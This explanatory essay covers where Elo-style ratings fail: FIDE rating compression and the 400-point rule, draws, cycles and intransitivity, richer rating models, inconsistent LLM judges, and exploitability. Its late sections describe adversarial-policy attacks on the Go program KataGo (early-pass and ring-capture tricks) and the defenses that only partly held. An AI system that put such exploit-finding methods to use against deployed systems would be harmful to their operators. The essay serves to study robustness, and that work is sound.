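Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, blamed the stretching of rating gaps mainly on newcomers. Many newcomers, often children, got first ratings that were too low. They then took points from established players, who became slightly underrated and took points from others in turn. By 2023, players who were 200 points ahead scored 68% instead of the expected 76%. Between ratings of 1000 and 2000, differences in performance were only about 60% as large as differences in rating.

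FIDE therefore compressed ratings below 2000 in March 2024, raising players at 1000 to 1400 and leaving players at 2000 unchanged. This alone cut the formula's odds for a 2000-rated player against one previously rated 1000 from 316:1 to 32:1.

Stretched ratings are less of a problem among masters, but the formula also fails when masters play much weaker opponents. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes Sonas' count of 199 games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents below 2000, in which the favorites scored 96.5%. FIDE's official table, which follows Elo's original normal curve, gives favorites 98% or more at such gaps and 100% once the gap exceeds 735 points, which taken literally means the weaker player never even draws.

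Players sometimes beat opponents rated far above them. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) lists defeats of players rated 776 (Anand), 877 and 1,022 points above their opponents. Under the Elo formula, the odds against these upsets are 87, 156 and 359 to 1. Game databases contain exhibition games and clerical errors, and three hand-picked results can't show how often such upsets happen, but we should expect some in a large enough collection of games.

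### The 400-point rule

For most of this period, FIDE treated any rating gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400 instead of using its own table's value for the actual gap, so no favorite had an expected score above 92%. The limit was 350 points until July 2009, according to Chess Daily News. The rule was meant to encourage grandmasters to enter open tournaments, where they risk losing points to much weaker players.

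From January 2022, FIDE let a player benefit from the rule only once per tournament. It lifted that restriction in March 2024, and in October 2025 it abolished the rule for players rated 2650 or more. Since December 2024, FIDE (2024) has not rated rapid and blitz games in which the players' ratings differ by 600 points or more and one player is rated above 2600.

According to TarjeiJS in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, prompted the October 2025 rule change by gaining nine points from American tournaments against much weaker opponents. The Polish grandmaster Bartlomiej Macieja objected that the formula underestimates weak players' chances when the rating gap is very large, so elite players would now lose points by playing normally. Sonas' figures support him. An elite player who scores 12.5 out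 of 13 against very weak opposition, about the usual result, would have gained five points under the old rule and would lose five under the new one. Sonas thought a cap at 500 or 600 points, which means an expected score of 96% or 98%, would probably be more realistic.

The rule may have distorted the ratings as well as the predictions. While it applied, a strong player could gain points by beating weak opponents, even when the wins were almost certain and so revealed almost nothing. A reader commenting on Sonas' 2011 article suggested that this might explain the whole shortfall. It probably explains only part, because favorites also fall short at gaps of 200 points, where the rule doesn't apply.

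### Crashes, illness and slips

Even with perfectly accurate ratings, the formula leaves out some ways of losing. Programs crash, players fall ill, and people sometimes pick up the wrong piece. Suppose that 1% of games turn into coin tosses for such reasons, and that the formula holds in the other 99%. The favorite's chance of winning is then

0.005 + 0.99 × (the formula's chance)

This lowers a 400-point favorite's chance of winning only slightly, from 90.9% to 90.5%. A 1,200-point favorite's chance falls from 99.9% to 99.4%, which means six losses in a thousand games instead of one. However large the gap, the favorite's chance can't exceed 99.5%, so a gap measured from direct games would never be more than about 920 points.

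A chain of closely matched players would still show the full 1,200-point gap, because accidents hardly affect the result of each link. The chain would estimate the difference in skill correctly but forecast the match incorrectly.

Accidents can't explain the shortfalls in Sonas' data, though. About 18% of games would have to be coin tosses to lower the favorite's score at a 500-point gap from 94.7% to 86.6%. Nobody could then score more than 91%, yet players rated in the 1900s score 97% against players rated in the 1000s. So at most 6% of those games can be coin tosses, and the 1% used here is only an assumption. In the 2011 data, favorites with leads of 700 to 900 points typically scored between 98% and 100%. Sonas saw some sign of a ceiling near 99%, but there were too few games to be sure.

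The ceiling on the favorite's chance of winning depends on the conditions. If accidents happen only to the favorite and always make it lose, a 1% accident rate limits its chance to 99% instead of 99.5%. The organizers can raise the ceiling by letting a crashed program restart or, if the contest can be repeated, by having the players play more than one game. With a 0.6% chance of losing each game, the favorite would lose a best-of-three match only about once in 9,000 matches if accidents in different games are independent.

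### One chance in 1.3 million

If we take Stockfish's CCRL rating of 3600 at face value, an ordinary amateur rated 1154 is 2,446 points below it. The formula then predicts that the amateur would score about one point in 1.3 million games, which would take more than 350 years to play at ten games a day.

If one game in 10,000 ended because the computer failed, the amateur would win about 130 games in 1.3 million by default, where the formula predicts one. If 1% of games were decided by coin toss, as assumed above, the amateur would win one game in 200, about 6,500 times the formula's figure. Almost all of the amateur's points would come from accidents, so the formula's figure describes a difference in skill but not the results of any real series of games.

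The figure isn't a reliable measure of skill either. FIDE's 2024 adjustment would have raised the amateur to 1492, changing the figure to about one in 186,000. If one engine point is worth 0.70 of a human point, the original gap gives one in 19,000, and if it is worth half a point, one in 1,100. Elo's original normal curve gives roughly one in 400 quadrillion. We can safely conclude from any of these numbers that the amateur will almost always lose, but we couldn't determine which is right from any set of games people could play.

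### When nearly every game is a draw

Dominance can also fail because both players are so good that they often draw. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) analyzed 7.67 million games and found that the share of draws rose from 22% at an average rating of 1800 to 40% at 2400. In correspondence chess, players can take days over each move and use engines. Glickman (2025) reports in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* that about 95% of correspondence games between top players end in draws.

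Glickman built a rating system for this situation, which the International Correspondence Chess Federation adopted in 2023. Let A's strength be *a*, B's *b* and their average *m*. Leaving out the advantage of the white pieces, the chances of an A win, a draw and a B win are in the ratio

e^(*a* − *m*) : e^(β₀ + β₁*m*) : e^(*b* − *m*)

β₀ sets how common draws are overall, and β₁ sets how quickly they increase with strength. The odds of A winning rather than B are still e^(*a* − *b*), as in the Bradley-Terry model. If both players improve by the same amount, these odds don't change, but when β₁ is positive, the draw term keeps growing until it is far larger than the other two.

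Suppose A wins ten decisive games for each one it loses. If 20% of their games are draws, A's expected score is 83%, which corresponds to a lead of 272 points in ordinary Elo. If 95% are draws, A's expected score is 52% and its lead is only 14 points. A is still ten times as likely to win as to lose, but it wins fewer than 5% of all games.

Strong engines have the same problem when they play each other. The Top Chess Engine Championship gets around it by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions, as The Spectator Australia explains. This reveals differences between engines, but the measured gaps then depend on which openings the organizers choose. From the normal starting position, the same two engines would draw more often and appear closer in strength.

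### How much room there is above the champion

If chess is a draw with perfect play, there is a limit to how far any player can get ahead of a very good one. Suppose Stockfish drew half its games against a perfect player and lost the rest. Its expected score would be 25%, which would put the perfect player 191 Elo points ahead. If Stockfish drew 90%, the lead would be 35 points. No improvement in skill could produce dominance over an opponent who draws this often.

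A human champion makes more mistakes, so a perfect player would have a larger lead over one. One way to estimate it is to see how fast mistakes decline as ratings rise. In University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 2+*, a set of course notes from 2025, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used Stockfish 16 to judge moves by players of different ratings. For the Chess Olympiad of September 2024, the average error per move, in pawns and scaled to the position, was close to a straight line:

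average error = 0.3549 − 0.0001114 × rating

If we extend the line, the error reaches zero at a rating of about 3186, about 400 points above a champion rated 2780. A player with that rating would have an expected score of 91% against the champion. In the chain from Bonn to Stockfish, that rating would correspond to about 0.37 human points per engine point, slightly below the lowest proposed rate.

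This estimate is weak evidence about perfect play. Zero error means complete agreement with Stockfish 16, which may be wrong. The strongest group of players in the data averaged about 2770, so the estimate extends the line more than 400 points beyond the data, and some of Regan's other samples fit a curve better. Regan trusts the engine's judgments only up to a level of about 3100. Still, the estimate is a reason to doubt that the champion could be 800 or 900 human points behind any player, a gap that the chain from Bonn implies if each engine point equals a human point.

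A ceiling would also help explain why gains between engines might not carry over to people. An engine that already makes very few mistakes improves by avoiding subtle ones, which another engine might exploit but a person usually wouldn't. From version 15 to version 19, Stockfish gained up to 186 points in its developers' tests. Suppose version 15 would score 98% against the champion. Even if all 186 points carried over, version 19 would score 99.3%, and detecting the difference would take a few hundred games against each version.

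## When A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C

Suppose A beats B in 80% of their games and B beats C in 80% of theirs, but A and C have never met. The odds in each pairing are 4 to 1, so the Bradley-Terry model makes A a 16-to-1 favorite over C, with a 94% chance of winning. If C would in fact beat A 80% of the time, the three players form a *cycle*, like rock, paper and scissors.

Games between A and B or between B and C can't reveal the mistake, no matter how many they play. Five games between A and C would usually reveal it. C would win at least three of the five 94% of the time, but if A really were a 16-to-1 favorite, C would do that in only about one of every 540 five-game matches.

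Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If all three pairs play equally often, every player wins half its games and all three get the same rating. The rating model then predicts a 50% chance of winning for every pair, an error of 30 percentage points in each case.

A game without cycles is *transitive*, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The Bradley-Terry model makes the stricter assumption that the game is *additive*, so the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C.

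### Splitting a table of results in two

A theorem called the *Hodge decomposition* splits a table of the log-odds for every pair of players into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) used it in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* to work out when Elo ratings can be right.

To find the transitive part, we average each player's log-odds of winning against everyone in the table, counting zero for the player against itself. This average is the player's rating, and the transitive part of each matchup is the difference between the two players' ratings. The remainder is the cyclic part, in which each player's advantages and disadvantages sum to zero.

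| Pair | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A over C | 1 | 2 | −1 |

A's rating is (0 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 1, B's is 0 and C's is −1. The cyclic part is a loop in which each player has an advantage of 1 over the next. Yet the game has no cycle, since A beats B 88%, B beats C 88% and A beats C 73% of the time. The name "cyclic part" is a little misleading because it covers every departure from additivity. Chaining through B would still wrongly predict that A beats C 98% of the time.

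In the 80% cycle, all the Elo ratings are zero and the whole table is cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo ratings can reproduce a table exactly only if the log-odds around every cycle of three players sum to zero. They sum to 4.16 in the 80% cycle and to 3 in the example above.

Additivity is a very strong assumption when there are many players. With 100 players, the transitive part has 99 free numbers and the cyclic part has 4,851, all of which the Bradley-Terry model sets to zero. This lets it predict thousands of unplayed matches from few results. Connecting 100 players takes at least 99 links, and that minimum is enough to determine the ratings but leaves no extra results to check them against.

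### The schedule changes the ratings

When a game isn't additive, ratings have to be wrong about some pairs, and which ones depends on the schedule. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that any such game has at least two schedules that lead to different final Elo ratings, meaning ratings that further games aren't expected to change.

The proof uses schedules without loops, where only one route connects any two players, so the final gap between two players is the sum of the log-odds along that route. If the game isn't additive, some pair of players can be connected by two routes with different sums. The final gap between them then depends on which route the schedule contains.

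In the 80% cycle, any of the three players can finish first, depending on which pair never meets. If A and C never meet, A finishes 241 points above B and 482 above C. If A and B never meet, B comes first and A last, and if B and C never meet, C comes first and B last.

Adding a few games between A and C only partly corrects the ratings. If A and C play a tenth as often as the other two pairs, A still finishes about 350 points above C. That gap implies an 88% chance of A beating C, although A wins only 20% of their games. An all-play-all tournament with A, C and ten players identical to B would have the same effect. Balduzzi and colleagues warn of this problem in rating AI agents, because adding copies of an agent that A beats can inflate A's rating.

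Hamilton and colleagues also proved that each connected schedule leads to exactly one set of final ratings. Ratings can therefore settle even in a game with many cycles, so a stable rating list is not evidence that the game is additive.

One suggested measure of how intransitive a game is compares the sizes of the transitive and cyclic parts of its win-rate table. This requires a win rate for every pair of agents, including pairs that have never met. We can't use Elo to estimate the missing win rates, because Elo assumes that the cyclic part is zero.

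### Trouble without any cycles

Elo ratings can mislead even when there are no cycles, because transitivity is weaker than additivity. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) give a family of three-player games that show this in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 99% of the time. Player 1 is the best in the sense that they are favored against either opponent.

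On a balanced schedule, player 1 wins 55% of its games and player 2 wins 72%. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that with a balanced schedule and unlimited data, Elo ranks players by their average win rates. Player 2 therefore gets the higher rating, by about 89 points. The ratings imply that player 1 would win 37% or 38% of games against player 2, but it actually wins 55%.

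The error is far worse if players 1 and 2 have never met and we compare them through player 3. Player 2's odds against player 3 are 99 to 1 and player 1's are 11 to 9, so the model makes player 2 an 81-to-1 favorite over player 1, even though player 1 would win more often than not. Player 1 might steer every game into complications where the better player's skill hardly matters. A comparison through a weak shared opponent measures only how reliably each player beats weak opponents, which is a different ability from beating strong ones.

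Tang and colleagues give an example that is more troubling still. It has five players, and a better player never does worse than a weaker one against any opponent. Player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time, but the two haven't met. The only route between them runs through players 4 and 5:

- player 2 beats player 4 70% of the time
- player 4 beats player 5 51% of the time
- player 3 beats player 5 99% of the time

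This route makes player 3 a 41-to-1 favorite over player 2. In a simulation of 10,000 games, the error bars for the two ratings were far apart, so the wrong order looked certain.

A chain can also underestimate a favorite. Hamilton and colleagues describe people who play only rock or scissors, with a coin toss to settle draws. Someone who plays rock 90% of the time wins 70% of games against someone who plays each equally often. That second player also wins 70% of games against someone who plays rock only 10% of the time. Chaining these results gives the first player an 84% chance of beating the third, but the true figure is 90%.

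### Giving each player more than one number

Balduzzi and colleagues extended Elo to allow for cycles. Their *multidimensional Elo* keeps the ordinary rating and gives each player two extra numbers, here called *c* and *d*, to approximate the cyclic part:

log-odds that A beats B = *a* − *b* + (*c*_A × *d*_B − *d*_A × *c*_B)

The term in brackets changes sign when A and B swap places, so one player's advantage is always the other's disadvantage. More pairs of numbers allow more complicated cycles.

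In results between eight Go programs, seven versions of AlphaGo and a program called Zen, three of the programs form a cycle. An AlphaGo version with a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat a version with a policy network, which suggests moves, in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen in practically every game. From these two results, you would expect the value version to be almost certain to beat Zen, but Zen won 60% of their games.

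| Pair | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Value version beats Zen | 40% | 58% | 46% |

Elo picks the wrong favorite in two of the three pairs, and the extended version gets all three right. But Balduzzi and colleagues checked both models against the same table of results they had used to fit them, so the extended version was describing a known cycle, which is easier than predicting an unknown one.

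Bertrand and colleagues use a simpler system. Their *disc rating* drops the ordinary rating and keeps only two numbers, *u* and *v*:

log-odds that A beats B = *u*_A × *v*_B − *v*_A × *u*_B

If everyone's *v* is 1, this is ordinary Elo. If we plot each player as a point with coordinates (*u*, *v*), each one beats everyone within half a turn around the origin in one direction and loses to everyone within half a turn in the other. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the game has cycles if the players surround the origin and is transitive if they all lie to one side of it.

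In the transitive case, the formula can be rewritten with a *strength* *s* (which is *u* / *v*) and a *consistency* *v*:

log-odds that A beats B = *v*_A × *v*_B × (*s*_A − *s*_B)

The stronger player is always the favorite, and consistency determines by how much. These ratings fit the earlier example of three players:

| Player | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 3.29 |
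| 3 | 0 | 1.00 |

Player 1 is the strongest but so inconsistent that its log-odds of beating player 2 are only 0.10 × 3.29 × 0.61 = 0.20, or a 55% chance of winning. Player 2's log-odds of beating player 3 are 3.29 × 1.00 × 1.40 = 4.6, or a 99% chance.

Disc ratings can fit any results among three players. If players 1 and 2 had never met, we could fit the other two results perfectly and still get any prediction for the missing match. Elo gives a definite answer there only because it assumes so much. Extra numbers become useful when each player has met many opponents, because we can then learn a player's consistency from other games.

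Bertrand and colleagues tested this by hiding 20% of the pairs in tables of results between computer players. Disc ratings predicted most of the hidden results better than Elo did, especially in games with many cycles. The gains were smaller with human StarCraft players, and the ratings needed an extra constraint to stop them from fitting noise.

They also looked at 4.7 million games between strong players on Lichess. When they kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, the fitted disc ratings were fully transitive. StarCraft looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The Lichess result is evidence for transitivity in chess, but people who play each other that often are probably close in strength, while claims of dominance concern pairs who are far apart.

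### Why cycles are commonest in the middle

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple proof that cycles exist in any rich game. The proof uses hypothetical players who communicate through their opening moves. Each player signals its own number, looks up in a prearranged table which of the two should win, and then plays to win or lose accordingly. The table can contain any cycle. Go players can signal about 1,000 bits before the outcome is settled, so Go has a cycle at least 2^1000 players long.

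Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that most games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how much cycling there is at that level. The very worst players lose to everybody and the very best beat nearly everybody, while in between, many styles beat one another in circles.

To test this, they created about 1,000 computer players for each game by varying how far ahead a program searched and its random choices. Some players were trying to lose. They worked out the result of every pairing, then looked for a mix of players that no single player could beat on average. They called the members of that mix the top cluster, removed them, and repeated the process until no players were left. A large cluster means that many styles are needed at that level because none beats all the others.

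The clusters were largest at middling skill and shrank toward the top in all nine real games studied, which included tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Go on a 3 × 3 board, and StarCraft. The StarCraft players came from the training of DeepMind's program AlphaStar, so they weren't an even sample of skill levels.

Blotto, a simple model of war, is an exception to the spinning top pattern. Two commanders secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and the larger force takes each one. Any fixed division loses to some other division, and the clusters keep growing as skill increases.

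Programs that search to different depths may not resemble people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, repeated the analysis with more than a billion records of human games from Lichess and another chess server. They measured the size of the clusters and the number of three-way cycles, and found the same shape, with the most cycling between about 1300 and 1700 points. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on Chinese chess, found a similar shape in human games from the site PlayOK. One reason for caution is that most chess players also have ratings between 1300 and 1700, and where many players are nearly equal, small errors in the estimated win rates can create false cycles.

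If chess is shaped like this, it helps the case for Stockfish, since both the program and the champion are near the top. A large rating gap also protects against cycles. If one engine point is worth half a human point, the chain from Bonn puts Stockfish 505 points above the champion. In the 80% cycle, C's style gives it an advantage of 241 points against A. If the champion's style gave him the same advantage against engines, Stockfish's lead would fall to 264 points and its expected score from 95% to 82%. It would still be a clear favorite but would no longer win nearly every game.

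All this evidence concerns players who happened to be in the pool. An opponent trained specifically to beat one player may do much better than the spinning top suggests.

### Wrong models that predict well

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight large collections of results and rejected it on all eight. The collections covered chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, the board game renju, the card game Hearthstone, and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI models gave the better answer.

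In their main test, Tang and colleagues fitted ratings to half the games and checked whether these ratings improved a new Bradley-Terry fit to the other half. They should not if the Bradley-Terry model is true. It is hard to say what this test detects, because each player's old rating is a fixed number that the new strengths could already account for. The test did not reject the model on the Chatbot Arena data, and Tang and colleagues rejected it by adding disc ratings instead.

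A further test, which is easier to interpret, adds each player's running Elo rating just before the game. This should not improve the fit if strengths are constant and the game is additive. Adding a fast-moving rating improved the fit on all eight collections, and adding a slow-moving one improved it on all but renju and StarCraft.

These rejections show that the model doesn't fit, but not that there are cycles. Running ratings would also help if players got better or worse over time, which they do. Testing for cycles directly is difficult because, as Tang and colleagues point out, most pairs of players in such collections have never met.

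They then compared how well the systems predicted the next result. The table gives the average log loss, a measure of error. Lower is better, and a coin toss scores 0.693. Their version of disc ratings used eight numbers per player.

| Data | Games per player | Elo | Disc ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.604 | 0.611 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.637 |
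| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 |

Elo usually does at least as well as disc ratings. TrueSkill, which like Elo gives each player a single strength, also beats disc ratings in chess and Go. Disc ratings, the richer model, clearly win only in Hearthstone. Forecasting from each pair's own record usually does worst.

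Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting a model's error into two parts. One comes from the model being wrong, and would remain even with the best possible ratings. The other comes from learning the ratings from limited data. A richer model reduces the first and increases the second. In their experiments with games that were transitive but not additive, Elo had lower error when data were sparse, and richer models matched or outperformed it as the number of games grew. They estimate that this happens at very roughly 1,000 games per player.

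This is a good argument for using Elo to forecast ordinary games, but a weaker one for using it to forecast an unplayed match between very unequal players. Most games in the chess data were between players within 20 percentile points of each other, so a system could be badly wrong about very unequal pairs and still score well.

### AI judges that contradict themselves

Many rankings of AI models now come from pairwise comparisons judged by another AI model. Here a cycle means the judge picks answer A over B, B over C, and C over A.

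Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cycles, depending on the judge. Random choices would produce 25%. But between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, and for fluency, one judge's figure reached two-thirds. In the worst case, 30% of Mistral Small's triples for a single document were cycles.

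Cycles can be rare among triples and still appear in a high share of documents, because each document's eight summaries make 56 triples. Even a rate of 0.8% gives nearly one cycle for every two documents. Gupta and Kumar also removed the cycles by reversing as few judgments as possible, but this didn't consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones. They concluded that the cycles were mostly scattered noise between summaries of similar quality.

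Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found higher rates for long answers to questions: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. They left out triples they considered untestable, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Gupta and Kumar's. All seven of these judges are older models, and newer ones may be more consistent.

These cycles also differ from AlphaGo's cycle with Zen, because Zen really won those games, while a judge's cycle may only mean that the judge couldn't decide. They still do similar damage to a ranking built from such judgments, because an answer's position depends on which other answers the judge compared it with.

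### Checks for a match that nobody has played

When A and C can't play each other, we can look for failures of additivity elsewhere in the comparison graph. If additivity holds, the log-odds around any loop of players who have met should sum to zero, apart from chance. A connected graph with *m* players and *L* linked pairs has *L* − *m* + 1 independent loops. The tennis graph that Han and colleagues built has 62,239, but a single chain has none, so it can't be tested this way.

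Suppose three players have each played the others 100 times and every record is 80–20. The log-odds for each pair have a variance of 1/80 + 1/20 = 0.0625, so their sum around the loop has a standard error of √0.1875 = 0.43. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, that sum is nearly ten standard errors from zero. The test is much less sensitive when the records are more lopsided. In a graph with thousands of loops, some will look inconsistent by chance.

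If there are several routes from A to C, we can also compare their separate predictions. Agreement is stronger evidence when the routes go through different kinds of player, because ten routes through ten copies of B would all repeat the same error. For the same reason, it helps to refit the ratings without some groups of opponents and see how much A's lead over C changes.

The most direct check is to hide pairs whose results we know, predict them from the other games, and see how large the errors are. The hidden pairs should resemble the missing one as closely as possible, both in rating gap and in the kinds of player. Suppose these predictions typically miss by 1 in log-odds, after allowing for chance. An estimate of 100 to 1 then typically ranges from 37 to 1 to 272 to 1, and an error of 2 in log-odds could bring it down to 14 to 1. We should add this uncertainty to the ordinary error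 bars.

The most useful loops for comparing Stockfish with the champion contain two programs and a group of people who have played both. With these loops, we can check whether the gap between the programs is the same size against people as it is when they play each other. The conversion rates between engine and human points suggest that it isn't, and that the log-odds around these loops therefore don't sum to zero.

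## Opponents who look for a weakness, and guarantees against every opponent

Even a rating that passes these checks is an average over the opponents a player has met, so it tells us little about how the player would do against an opponent who studies them and prepares. In the online war game Generals.io, a new program has topped every weekly ranking since it appeared and has beaten Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the program superhuman based on such records. They are good evidence that it would beat most current players, but they would look the same if it had a fatal weakness that none of its opponents had found yet.

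### Best responses and exploitability

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the three moves are equally common among opponents, someone who always plays rock wins a third of the games, ties a third and loses a third, for an average of zero. Someone who picks a move at random each time also averages zero. A rating system would give these two players the same rating, but anyone who notices the first player's habit can play paper and win every game.

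Paper is the *best response* to always playing rock, the strategy that scores highest against it. A player's *exploitability* is how much it loses on average to its best response. The rock player's exploitability is 1 point per game, and the random player's is 0. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 0.25 points per game to an opponent who always plays paper.

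If the game favors one seat, we also have to subtract what the opponent could have won from a perfect player. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives the general definition for two-player zero-sum games:

exploitability of A = the most any opponent can average against A − what that opponent would average if both sides played perfectly

A strategy with zero exploitability is safe against every opponent, but it isn't always the best way to win a tournament. In a field of rock players, the random player would only tie with each of them on average. A paper player would beat them all and come first, despite being just as exploitable as they are. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the same problem in tests of game-playing programs, where an agent can score well against fixed opponents by exploiting their particular flaws,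 even if it has serious flaws of its own.

Exploitability is hard to measure in large games because computing an exact best response is infeasible. Researchers can instead train an opponent to beat one particular player and measure how much it wins. The result is a lower bound, since a better opponent might win more. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used this method on Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Opponents trained against an early version won about 1.0 units per round, and those trained against later versions won about 0.25. Solly had probably become less exploitable, but the same drop could occur if its remaining weaknesses were harder for this kind of training to find.

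### A bad Go player that beats KataGo

The best-known test of this kind appears in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), first released in 2022. The target was KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learned by playing against itself. KataGo chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches.

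Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, in games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When looking ahead, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network without limit but had no access to its weights. The adversary started with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

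The first adversary lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game when the adversary had more points under the computer scoring rules KataGo was using. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

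They repeated the training against the patched KataGo. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

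The adversary is so bad at ordinary Go that even amateurs beat it. The results therefore form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo means odds of 36 to 1, or a lead of about 620 Elo points. If we chained the results, we would rate the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, which is already far above every human.

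In the spinning-top picture of games, cycles should be rare among players as strong as KataGo, but this cycle runs from the top of the strength scale almost to the bottom. A sample of players trying to play good Go would hardly ever include the adversary, so it would not reveal the cycle.

### People learn the trick

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win almost no games against such programs.

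People were much better at applying the idea to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help on a public Go server, where he won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other strong programs that are vulnerable to the same attack.

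Being excellent at Go isn't enough to do this. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat a later version of KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage in each game, as 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported. Pelrine is a far weaker player than Shin, but he knew where KataGo was vulnerable.

KataGo came out in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals used it to practice and to analyze games. Its developer, lightvector, recalled in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the problem with ring-shaped groups first came to light in about 2020 or 2021 and that other programs shared it. Yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before them. No human is known to have found a reliable way to beat Stockfish, but KataGo's case weakens that evidence, because the same was true of KataGo until somebody trained a program to look for one.

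### Defenses that worked until the next attack

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games (0.08% at first) from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new network searching only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

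Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense further and tried two more. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the second, they trained a new Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small local patches of the board, and they suspected that this made large rings hard to recognize.

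The table shows how often newly trained attackers won with the ring attack.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practiced ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more practice still | 65,536 | 56% |
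| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each of these win rates shows only that an attack at least this good exists. We can't use them to rank the defenses, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The rise from 47% to 65% doesn't mean that more practice made KataGo worse.

The defenses helped. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of KataGo's computing, beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits but only 4% of the time at 4,096. The final adversary, which won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, needed 26% of KataGo's computing.

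Practice against rings also did not prevent a different kind of attack. One adversary got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating positions then stopped the network from taking a stone back. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

To a human, the various rings look much alike and are equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays opponents of its own strength and style has little incentive to explore strange positions. They also found that, over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. A program trained against enough different attacks might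 therefore become robust, but nobody has shown how many are enough.

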